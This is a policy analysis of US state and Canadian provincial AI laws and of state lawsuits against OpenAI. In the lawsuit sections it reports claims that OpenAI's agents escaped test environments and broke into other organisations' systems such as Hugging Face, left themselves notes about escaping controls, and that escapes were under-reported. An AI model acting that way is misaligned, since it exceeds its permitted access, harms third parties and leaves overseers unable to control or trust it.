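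The laws differ mainly in how far they protect minors. Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, both passed in March 2026, take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest in minors or fostering emotional dependence, as MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* explains. Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and protocols for identifying signs of eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts. MultiState adds that neither law clearly separates companions from customer-service bots.

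Small differences between state laws add up, as with the rules on reminders. MultiState's later survey, *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), found that some states require a reminder every three hours for minors, others require one every hour for minors, and others add a reminder every three hours for adults. A company can comply with all of these rules by reminding every user hourly, but this annoys adults. Oregon's rule is harder to apply nationally because an operator has to decide what counts as simulated romance and which users are under 18. A lax filter harms children, and a strict one spoils lawful entertainment for adults.

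In *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, the advocacy group Public Citizen distinguishes between laws that protect minors from manipulative features and laws that address only extreme harms. It says Georgia's SB 540 protects minors from some manipulative features, while the new Idaho and Iowa laws address only extreme harms. This distinction is more useful than a count of states with laws, because a chatbot can comply with every rule about suicide and explicit images and still tell a child that it will be lonely if she logs off.

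On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a far stricter California bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of specified harmful conduct. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), Newsom thought the bill so broad that it might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots. His reading was plausible, because people can get a general-purpose model to say almost anything, so few companies could have shown that theirs met the standard. Newsom promised to work with legislators on a new bill in 2026.

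The result was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Raine, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental-health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the operator must alert the user's parents. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability. OpenAI supported the bill, and an earlier version passed the state Senate 39 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

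The duty to alert parents goes well beyond SB 243, which lets a company meet its duty by showing a teenager a phone number. An alerted parent can remove a danger from the house or take the child to a doctor. But an alert could also make things worse for a child whose distress comes from a parent, and some teenagers will stop confiding in the chatbot once they know about the rule. The duty's benefit will depend on how operators handle those cases and how often the detector is wrong.

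### AI therapy

Illinois regulated a narrower activity more severely. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Governor Pritzker signed in August 2025, bans the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Southern Illinois Now reported that licensed professionals may still use it for administrative and supplementary support. For example, a therapist can use software to draft appointment letters or, with the client's consent, to transcribe a session. Nobody may offer the public AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state's professional regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

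The act doesn't mention companion chatbots, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) notes that this law and a similar one in Nevada reach them through the service they provide. Offering or practising therapy triggers the act's duty, which binds companies as well as professionals. The state doesn't have to prove that the advice was bad, so an AI therapist would be illegal even if it helped every user.

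That makes the act a licensing law as much as a safety law, and its supporters were open about this. Southern Illinois Now gives its aims as protecting patients from unqualified AI products and protecting the jobs of qualified providers. The job-protection aim doesn't undermine the case for safety, but it gives professional groups a reason to support a ban even where software would be better than a waiting list. Utah's 2025 law, HB 452, instead permits mental-health chatbots, requires them to disclose that they are AI, restricts advertising in the conversation and bars companies from selling users' health information. Utah's approach suits places with few therapists if the chatbots work, but Illinois's is safer if they mostly don't.

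The boundary of the Illinois ban is uncertain. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy". A chatbot sold as an AI therapist is clearly outside these exceptions. It is much less clear whether a chatbot sold as a friend provides therapy if it discusses a user's depression every evening. The Illinois Senate tried to clarify the boundary with SB 316, the *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act*, which had passed only that chamber by June 2026. The bill would exempt a companion that complies with its rules and "does not provide therapy or psychotherapy services". This exemption is nearly circular, because a chatbot that provides no therapy already had little need of one.

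### A 15-year-old's conversation

Suppose Maya, who is 15, gave her real date of birth when she signed up for a companion app. One Saturday she talks to it from 2 p.m. to 9 p.m. At 4 p.m. she writes that she wants to hurt herself. At 6 p.m. the chatbot, playing her boyfriend, begins a sexual scene in words. The app meets both states' definitions of a companion and does not advertise therapy.

| Moment | California, SB 243 | New York, companion law | Illinois, therapy act | Illinois, SB 316 if enacted as the Senate passed it |
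|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m., conversation starts | Disclose that it is AI | State that it is not human | No duty | State that it is not human |
| 4 p.m., self-harm message | Refer to a crisis service under the protocol | Detect and refer to a crisis service | No duty | Detect, refer, and take measures against content encouraging self-harm |
| 5 p.m. and 8 p.m. | Remind her to take a break and that it is AI | Repeat that it is not human | No duty | Repeat that it is not human |
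| 6 p.m., sexual scene | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct encouragement | No duty | No duty | Reasonable measures against material harmful to minors |

SB 243 covers explicit images and statements that Maya should engage in sexually explicit conduct. A written romance that contains neither, such as the 6 p.m. scene, may be lawful under SB 243. Oregon's ban on simulated romance would apply to the scene from January 2027.

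In Illinois, Maya's protection currently depends on how the company describes and runs the app. If the company advertised the same chatbot as a therapist, offering it to anyone in the state would be illegal, regardless of what Maya wrote or how well the app responded. A court might also find that the conversation at 4 p.m. had become therapy, but the act's text doesn't settle that.

If Maya had claimed to be 21, California's crisis protocol would still apply, since it protects every user. The break reminders and sexual-content rules would apply only if the company learned her age some other way. If she mentioned her fifteenth birthday in the chat, lawyers could dispute whether the company then "knew" her age. SB 316 counts an age given in a conversation, or one the company has inferred for advertising, as a source of knowledge. It doesn't require companies to collect new information about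 age. New York's duties would be the same whatever her age.

Adam's Law will change the California column most at 4 p.m., when the operator will have to alert Maya's parents if it detects a threat of self-harm. The law's time limits will also affect a seven-hour session. An operator that believes Maya is 21 has no obvious reason to alert her parents or limit her time.

### Tools that make nude images

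Most state deepfake laws punish the person who makes or shares a fake image. Minnesota's HF 1606, in force since August 2026, targets the supplier of the tool by banning services that let users turn pictures of identifiable people into realistic nude images, often called nudification. The penalty can reach $500,000 per violation, half the maximum fine for a first breach of SB 53.

A supplier is easier to find than thousands of anonymous users, many of them schoolchildren, and stopping the supplier prevents the images from being made. Laws against sharing usually help the victim only after her classmates have seen the picture. Minnesota's rule depends on what the service lets a user produce, and the state doesn't have to show that the company meant to harm anybody.

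That test is easy to apply to an app built to undress photographs but much harder to apply to a general image generator. The generator's developer may prohibit nude images of real people and block nearly all requests for them, but some users will get around the filter. If a filter stops 99.9 per cent of 100,000 attempts, the remaining 100 images could in principle expose the company to $50 million in penalties. Under a design test, liability would depend on whether the filter was reasonable, which is fairer to careful developers but lets careless ones argue at length about what was feasible. The law faces a challenge on free-speech grounds.

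Other rules on AI output require labels instead of banning content. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024, which AB 853 updated in 2025, requires developers of generative AI to include provenance data, a record of where content came from, in their tools' output. The requirement applies when the tool produces an image, whether or not the image deceives anyone. DLA Piper describes the update alongside SB 243.

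### Texas and the intent test

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149) took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system in the state, and most of its prohibitions depend on intent. They may not build or deploy a system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. They also may not do so with the sole intent of infringing constitutional rights or producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. Separate provisions stop government bodies from using AI for social scoring, which ranks people by their behaviour or personal characteristics.

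Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and a company gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can seek a penalty. The maximum penalty for a violation that the company cannot fix is $200,000. A company also has a defence if it found the problem through its own testing and otherwise follows a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology.

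Intent is hard to prove against the developer of a general-purpose model. If a chatbot in Texas had encouraged Maya to hurt herself, the state would need evidence that its maker or deployer intended that result. Carelessness wouldn't be enough, and internal emails showing that staff knew of the danger might not be either. "Sole intent" is even harder to prove, since the seller of an image generator can nearly always point to some innocent use. The act covers businesses that set out to do harm, though other Texas law often would too, and it gives honest but negligent companies little reason to change.

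Developers can't predict everything a general-purpose model will say, and broad liability for its answers could make them withdraw useful products. These are reasonable grounds for giving some defence to developers who take care, but they don't justify the Texas approach of also shielding developers who take none.

### What Colorado's 2024 law required

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that made a consequential decision about a person or were a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions were those about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services.

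Colorado's law aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment "or impact" that disfavoured people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Hiring software that marks down applicants with gaps in their employment might approve 50 of every 100 men and 25 of every 100 women, even if its makers never gave it anyone's sex. In Texas, that disparity alone does not prove an intent to discriminate. Because Colorado's definition included impact, the disparity could have counted as algorithmic discrimination there if it was unlawful under discrimination law.

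Colorado's law required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. A company that followed the statute's procedures was presumed to have done so. A disparity in outcomes counted as the harm, but whether the company had broken the law depended on its precautions.

A developer had to give its customers documentation on a system's data, limits and risks, publish a summary of its high-risk systems, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused discrimination. A deployer had to have a risk-management programme and carry out an impact assessment at least once a year. It also had to tell people when it was using a high-risk system to make a decision about them, explain an unfavourable decision, and let them correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human. Businesses with fewer than 50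 employees could avoid some of these duties. New York City's rule for hiring tools covers only employment and centres on a bias audit.

### The delays, the lawsuit and the replacement

Polis signed the bill with open reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They failed to do so in the spring of 2025 and again in a special session that August, when negotiations broke down over how to divide liability between developers and the businesses that use their products. The legislature agreed only to postpone the law until 30 June 2026.

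xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and maker of the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the law on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that it violated the company's freedom of speech. On 24 April the US Justice Department moved to intervene on xAI's side. It based its argument on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which limits when governments can treat people differently by race or sex.

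The department argued that the law required some discrimination, because making companies guard against unequal impact would push them to adjust results according to race or sex. It argued that the law also permitted further discrimination for purposes the state approved of, because the statute's definition of discrimination excluded the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

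The objection to the diversity exception is the stronger one, because the Supreme Court has become very sceptical of racial classifications that pursue diversity, and Colorado would have had to justify writing one into law. The argument about impact is weaker because a company can often reduce a disparity without looking at anyone's race or sex, for instance by dropping a penalty for employment gaps if these don't predict performance. The definition also covered only unlawful impact. Federal employment law has restricted some practices with an unequal impact for decades, so an equal-protection ruling against that part of Colorado's act could have threatened much older statutes.

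In May 2026, before any court had decided the point, Colorado repealed the 2024 law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Duty | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Deployers | Dropped |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
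| Give business customers documentation | Developers | Kept in narrower form |
| Tell people that software plays a part in the decision | Deployers | Kept |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Deployers | Kept |
| Let people correct data and ask for human review | Deployers | Kept |

The new law applies when automated technology materially influences a consequential decision. The rejected woman in the hiring example would still learn that software was used in the decision, and could ask a person to review it. But the employer would no longer have to check whether the software approved women at half the rate of men, and she could hardly discover such a disparity from her own case. Ordinary discrimination law still applies if someone does discover it.

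xAI and the Justice Department had asked the court to stop Colorado from enforcing duties that the repeal eliminated, and courts ordinarily treat such a claim as moot. The equal-protection argument remains untested, and the department can still use it against another state.

### Why Colorado retreated

The legislative calendar can explain why Colorado dropped its 2024 law in May, soon after the federal government intervened in late April. The state's regular session ends in May and the law was due to take effect on 30 June, so legislators who wanted to change it had to act then. A working group that Polis had convened published a draft replacement in March, before xAI sued, and that draft already abandoned the duty of care in favour of notice and human review.

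Industry opposition probably did more than the federal lawsuit to set the direction of Colorado's retreat. Technology companies and local start-ups had complained since 2024 about the cost of impact assessments and about liability for unintended disparities, and SB 26-189 removes both. Texas and Virginia also retreated, though neither faced a federal lawsuit over AI. Texas legislators began with a bill much like Colorado's but abandoned it for the intent-based HB 149 in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill that year.

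Governor Polis made the difference for the companies in Colorado. Lobbying alone doesn't explain their win, because Democrats controlled the legislature and had passed the law over similar objections. Polis had founded internet companies before entering politics, disliked the law from the day he signed it, and could veto any attempt to strengthen it. The law's defenders blocked amendments for a time in 2025, but they couldn't win his support. After each delay, they were still defending a law that had not yet helped anyone.

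Federal pressure probably had a small effect. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had singled out Colorado's law for criticism, and the Justice Department's motion made the law harder to keep. This may have persuaded some of its defenders to accept the March draft instead of holding out for more. Crediting the pressure with the repeal itself would require evidence that the draft was failing before April, and the public record suggests it was not.

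Colorado continued to regulate AI. It passed a chatbot law in 2026 and appears in Eichen and Leong's list of states with such laws. This fits an explanation based on industry and state politics, since companies oppose rules protecting children far less than they oppose liability for discrimination. The law is limited evidence against federal influence, because the December order included a request that Congress leave state child-safety laws alone.

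## Can states act against AI developers without new AI laws?

States can sue AI developers under existing law. At least ten states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, relying mainly on existing consumer-protection law, and only one of them, California, has a frontier-model law. An attorney general can bring such a case without a new statute because, as the privacy group EPIC says of Florida's suit, no law has an exemption for AI.

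### How a consumer-protection case works

Every state bans deceptive business practices, and nearly all ban unfair ones. A practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive, just as a false statement can. In most states the attorney general doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone or that a customer lost money.

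Suppose an AI company advertises that a person reviews every conversation in which a teenager mentions suicide, but staff read only one in twenty. The state could prove deception with the advertisement and the company's records, without having to find a teenager who was harmed.

A practice can be unfair even without a misleading statement. Many states follow the federal test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits don't outweigh it. Other states use an older and looser test based on whether the practice is unethical, oppressive or against public policy. California's Unfair Competition Law also bans "unlawful" practices, so a company that breaks another law can also be liable under this one.

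The state has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. If it wins, the court can impose a penalty for each violation. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and PPC Land puts Florida's maximum at $10,000. The total depends on how the judge counts violations. If a false safety claim reached 100,000 Californians and the judge counted one violation per person, the penalty would be $250 million per defendant. By comparison, the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

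Courts can also order a company to refund customers, give up its profits or delete data it collected unlawfully. Data is hard to remove from a model trained on it, because the model doesn't store it as separate records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, has therefore sometimes made companies delete the model too, as it did with the photo app Everalbum in 2021.

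The most powerful remedy for frontier AI is an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A rich company can afford to pay penalties for past conduct, but an injunction controls what it does next, and disobeying one is contempt of court.

### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's Kris Mayes are Republicans. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and letting it harm minors. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the legal theories the states share.

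| Arizona's theory | Type of claim | What OpenAI is likely to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| False statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings | Deception | Whether the statements were specific enough to be false |
| Hiding design features that make users dependent, such as flattery and a human-like manner | Deception by omission | Whether users would have acted differently had they known |
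| Selling a dangerous, addictive product without adequate testing or age checks | Unfairness | How much testing is adequate, and whether the benefits outweigh the harm |
| Offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice | Unfairness | Whether users could have avoided harm by checking the advice |
| Failing to secure test environments and hiding the hacks that resulted | Deception | Whether the security of tests matters to someone choosing a chatbot |

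The claim about false statements is the most conventional. An app-store age rating or a promise of human oversight is a specific statement that a court can compare with the facts. It is harder to base a claim on the word "safe" alone, because courts often dismiss vague praise as sales talk that no reasonable person takes literally.

The claim about insecure tests is the furthest from ordinary consumer law. In 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, but the direct victims were mostly not ChatGPT customers, and the tests involved no sale. Arizona therefore has to show that OpenAI hid a failure of research security from consumers. It can argue that people who tell a company about their medical worries care whether it can control its own software. That is plausible, but a judge could find that few people consider this when choosing a chatbot.

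Some states also invoke other law. Arkansas alleges negligence, public nuisance, defective design and breaches of its children's privacy statute. Montana relies on its privacy law, which restricts design features that prolong a minor's use without consent. Iowa asks for higher penalties for harm to older people. The remedies sought go well beyond better warnings for teenagers. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that the models were aligned with human values, a condition that no state frontier law imposes.

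Zweifel-Keegan explains that the attorneys general coordinated the suits but filed them separately to try them before local juries. They wanted to avoid what happened after Florida sued Meta in a Florida federal court in 2023, when the case became part of a large group of social-media suits before one judge in California. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* (2024) reports that the judge refused to send most of the case back to Florida. Federal courts can't combine cases this way if the cases stay in state court and raise only state law.

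Separate suits also increase OpenAI's risk. It could win in seven states and still have to change ChatGPT because of an order in the eighth. The disadvantages for the states are that each has to pay for its own case and that two courts could issue conflicting orders.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wanted policies that applied to the whole industry and "not just one company", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). As of early December 2026, none of the eight courts is known to have ruled on the claims.

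### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida had sued first, on 1 June 2026, in the circuit court of Highlands County. Its complaint names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges deceptive and unfair practices, negligence and public nuisance.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court. The complaint cites a federal children's privacy law, but *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) notes that the complaint makes no federal claim. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge found no federal jurisdiction and no "complete preemption", which occurs when a federal law replaces state law so fully that a state claim becomes a federal one. This is the most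 important known ruling in the state cases so far, but it decides only which court hears the case. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims.

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would require OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop misrepresenting its safety, and stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. In the motion, Uthmeier also objects to the chatbot speaking in the first person.

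Florida's request about new models rests largely on public nuisance, an old doctrine that prohibits interfering with public rights, for example by blocking a road or polluting a river. The doctrine is useful to Florida because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI told its customers. The motion calls the company "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026).

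Florida also cites warnings from within the industry. It quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, on the risk of an irreversible loss of control, and an open letter in which 1,300 AI workers called for enforced slowdowns if necessary. Florida argues in its motion that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". These warnings are good evidence that prosecutors didn't invent the danger, but weaker evidence that OpenAI consents to being restrained, because a company can want a limit on every developer and still reasonably oppose one that binds it alone.

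### Would the injunction be a frontier rule made by a judge?

The order would make one company's development of new models depend on "third-party approved safety guardrails", which is close to requiring a licence. California, New York and Illinois all let developers judge whether their own precautions are good enough, so a Florida circuit judge would in effect be imposing a stricter rule on that company than any state legislature has passed.

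The order would differ from a statute in that it would not bind Google or Anthropic, OpenAI could appeal it, and the judge could revise it as the evidence changed. Judges sometimes supervise complicated institutions for years, including prisons and police departments, usually with the help of an expert monitor. So the subject's technical difficulty isn't enough reason for a judge to refuse the order.

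To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a party normally has to show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, and that the order serves the public interest. Courts may relax the harm requirement when a state is enforcing its own laws. Even so, the motion itself says that OpenAI's agents have not compromised a water supply or a power grid "yet". Slashdot also linked to a report that OpenAI had paused model training to build more safeguards. That makes an emergency order look less urgent, although OpenAI could end a voluntary pause at any time.

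An injunction should also fit the wrong the state has proved. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, the natural remedy is to stop the misleading statements and change the product. A ban on developing new models would require the nuisance claim to succeed, and courts have been wary of extending nuisance law to cover whole industries. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not extend to making and selling prescription opioids. Florida's courts don't have to follow that ruling, but they will face the same concern that nuisance claims could make judges regulators of any product with serious risks.

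An injunction would also be hard to word. It must state clearly what the company may not do, since disobedience is punishable. Florida would need to specify who may approve the guardrails, what the guardrails must achieve, and whether fine-tuning an existing model counts as developing a new one. OpenAI could also argue that most of this work happens outside Florida, and that an order about how a chatbot speaks restricts speech. It has already raised the First Amendment in a private suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

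The requests about false statements and children's data are therefore much more likely to succeed than the request to ban new models. Digital Policy Alert lists the motion as under deliberation.

### What investigations can uncover

Attorneys general can demand documents before they sue, which may prove as useful as suing. In August 2026 Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led a coalition of 15 states, all with Republican attorneys general, that wrote to OpenAI about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the states told OpenAI to keep every record of the breach, including notes that its agent had left for itself about escaping its controls. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that the coalition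 thought OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws. A company that destroys records after receiving such a letter risks severe sanctions in any later case, though the letter itself doesn't prove a violation.

In California, such an inquiry may have revealed incidents that OpenAI had not made public. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's summary, his complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that agents had escaped its control over 80 times in tests, though it had made only 27 of these cases public.

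Bonta could already enforce SB 53, but Xinhua describes claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. This may be because SB 53's list of critical safety incidents is narrow, and the Hugging Face breach exposed data without injuring anyone. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

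### Strengths and weaknesses

States can act faster under older laws than by passing new ones. Florida asked for limits on new models two months after the Hugging Face breach became public, whereas California took more than a year and a half to move from SB 1047 to SB 53. The older laws' broad wording also lets attorneys general pursue products that legislators did not foresee. Using these laws attracts Republicans who might vote against an AI regulator but are comfortable suing a company for lying to parents. States won $942 million from Meta with the same approach, according to Newsroom America.

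But states usually enforce consumer law after people have been harmed. The states' evidence against OpenAI includes conversations with people who have already come to harm. A penalty years later is a poor response to a risk that could kill thousands of people at once. Courts can order precautions in advance, as Florida hopes they will, but they are most willing to do so when harm has already happened.

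The standards are uncertain too. A ban on "unfair" practices doesn't specify how secure a test environment has to be, so developers learn the standard from judgments against other companies. Many cases, however, end in settlements that leave the legal question open. This uncertainty may lead careful developers to overspend on precautions that no court would require, and it lets reckless ones claim that nobody told them the rule.

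Deception claims are also weak because they depend on what the company has said. A state can easily sue a developer that promises human oversight and fails to provide it, but if the developer promised nothing, the state has to argue omission or unfairness, which is harder. OpenAI's published incident reports have become evidence against it, which gives other developers an incentive to disclose less. Frontier laws reduce that incentive by making some disclosures compulsory.

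### Why Washington finds general laws harder to displace

President Trump's order of December 2025 and the bills that followed it target state AI laws. A consumer-fraud statute that also covers used cars and diet pills is not obviously an AI law. Courts generally presume that Congress doesn't mean to displace state law in areas that states have long regulated, such as consumer protection, unless it says so clearly. Congress could do that, but it would then have to justify letting AI companies mislead customers when other businesses can't. For this reason, federal bills to override state AI laws often exempt general laws.

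The federal government also applies much the same standard. Many state statutes copy the FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC reportedly sent its own document demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on the day of the eight suits. Federal lawyers would find it awkward to argue that state investigations into the same conduct obstruct national policy.

Federal law can still override general state laws. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked injured patients' claims about its safety, even though the claims relied on ordinary negligence law that applies to every product. If Congress created a federal approval process for frontier models and overrode conflicting state requirements, a court could decide that an injunction like Florida's was blocked too. A case about a false age rating would be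 much more likely to survive, because a state court can stop a false claim without deciding how developers should build their models.

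## What have provinces and cities in other countries done?

Quebec, Ontario, Shenzhen and Shanghai have made AI rules that cover automated decisions, job advertisements, public bodies and the promotion of local industry, but none has a counterpart to California's SB 53. Canada's provinces have constitutional powers that the federal government can't take away, while Chinese cities have only the powers that the national government lets them use.

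### Canada's lapsed federal bill

Canada's federal government proposed a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), in June 2022. It was part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the country's private-sector privacy law, as the law firm Fasken (2025) explains. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, a category the original bill left to be defined by regulation. In 2023 the government proposed amendments with separate duties for general-purpose systems, so the act might eventually have applied to developers of frontier models.

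AIDA's main duties applied only to AI in international or interprovincial trade, a limit that reflects Canada's constitution. The federal Parliament has power over "trade and commerce", but the provinces have power over "property and civil rights", which includes most contracts, jobs and consumer purchases. Courts have read the federal power narrowly to leave room for the provincial one. In 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected a proposed national securities law because the provinces were responsible for regulating that industry day to day. AIDA could have faced a similar objection.

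No court had to decide, because AIDA lapsed without a final vote, two and a half years after its introduction. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament prorogued, which ends a session. A House of Commons committee was still going through C-27 clause by clause, according to Gowling WLG. Blakes' *Digital policy issues face uncertain future after prorogation of Parliament* explains that prorogation ends all pending bills and that a government has to reintroduce them and start again.

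The government's next attempt is narrower. In June 2026 it introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in the same two weeks as a new AI strategy and a privacy bill (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). C-34 would require AI chatbot companies to act "responsibly", reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*, 2026). A new Digital Safety Commission could impose penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 per cent of global revenue.

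C-34 is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a House committee would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so some version will probably pass. Its effect is harder to predict because the bill leaves many issues to regulations. The law professor Michael Geist raised this concern before the committee in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). In substance, C-34 is much closer to California's chatbot law, SB 243, than to SB 53.

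### Quebec's rule on automated decisions

Quebec passed *An Act to modernize legislative provisions* (2021), usually called Law 25, in September 2021, before AIDA existed. The law rewrote the province's privacy statutes and added a rule on automated decisions. That rule took effect for businesses on 22 September 2023, according to the timetable in Fasken's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector annotated*.

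The rule, section 12.1 of Quebec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (1993), applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing". If an online lender in Montreal uses software that refuses a man a loan, for example, it must tell him that the decision was automated, at the latest when it tells him the result. If he asks, it must also tell him which personal information it used, the main reasons and factors behind the refusal, and that he has a right to have the information corrected. He must be able to put his case to an employee who can review the decision. The lender must keep the information for at least a year, which helps if he disputes the decision later.

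The word "exclusively" greatly limits section 12.1, which does not apply if an employee reads the software's recommendation and refuses the loan herself. Colorado's replacement law covers technology that materially influences a decision, so it would probably apply whether the software or the employee refused the loan. Quebec's text also leaves open whether an employee who approves every recommendation in two seconds has really made the decision. Section 12.1 does not require the lender to test whether its software treats groups differently.

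Quebec's privacy regulator can impose a penalty of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, on a company that breaks section 12.1. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion dollars, the maximum is 400 million. A company that disobeys an order from the regulator commits an offence and can be fined up to 25 million dollars or 4 per cent of turnover. Both maximums are far higher than the one in SB 53.

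Another section of the act comes closer to regulating model development. It requires a business to assess the privacy effects of any project to "acquire, develop or overhaul" an information system that involves personal information. Training a large model on Quebecers' posts and messages could fall under that duty. But the assessment is about privacy, so a developer could complete it properly without asking whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

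Canada's federal cabinet can exempt businesses from the national privacy law for their activities within a province that has a "substantially similar" law, and it did so for Quebec in 2003. The federal law still covers data that crosses provincial borders. The arrangement spares local firms from following two privacy laws for the same transaction, and it lets Quebec set stricter rules than the rest of the country.

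### Ontario's public bodies and employers

Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* covers AI in government but so far requires very little. Its AI duties bind only the public bodies that the provincial cabinet names in a regulation, and only in the circumstances it specifies. Those bodies, which could include hospitals, universities, municipalities and school boards, would have to tell the public how they use AI, manage its risks, set up an accountability framework and, in some cases, have a person oversee the system.

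The cabinet has made two regulations under the act, one on cyber security and one on students' data, which took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page. Neither sets rules on AI, as the law firm Hicks Morley pointed out when the province filed them (Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026)). Christopher Parsons of the provincial privacy commissioner's office called the act "no more than an empty shell" (Urosevic's *Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns* (2026)). In September 2026, the OECD's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2026) still described the AI part of the act as a set of powers to make regulations.

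Regulations would not solve every problem with the act. It creates no duty of care that a private person could sue over, any other provincial statute prevails over it in a conflict, and breaking it does not invalidate a decision. If a school board used a prohibited system to refuse a child a place, the parents would need some other law to overturn the refusal. Ontario's ministries and agencies must follow a separate directive on responsible AI, but this is an internal government instruction and doesn't cover most hospitals or schools.

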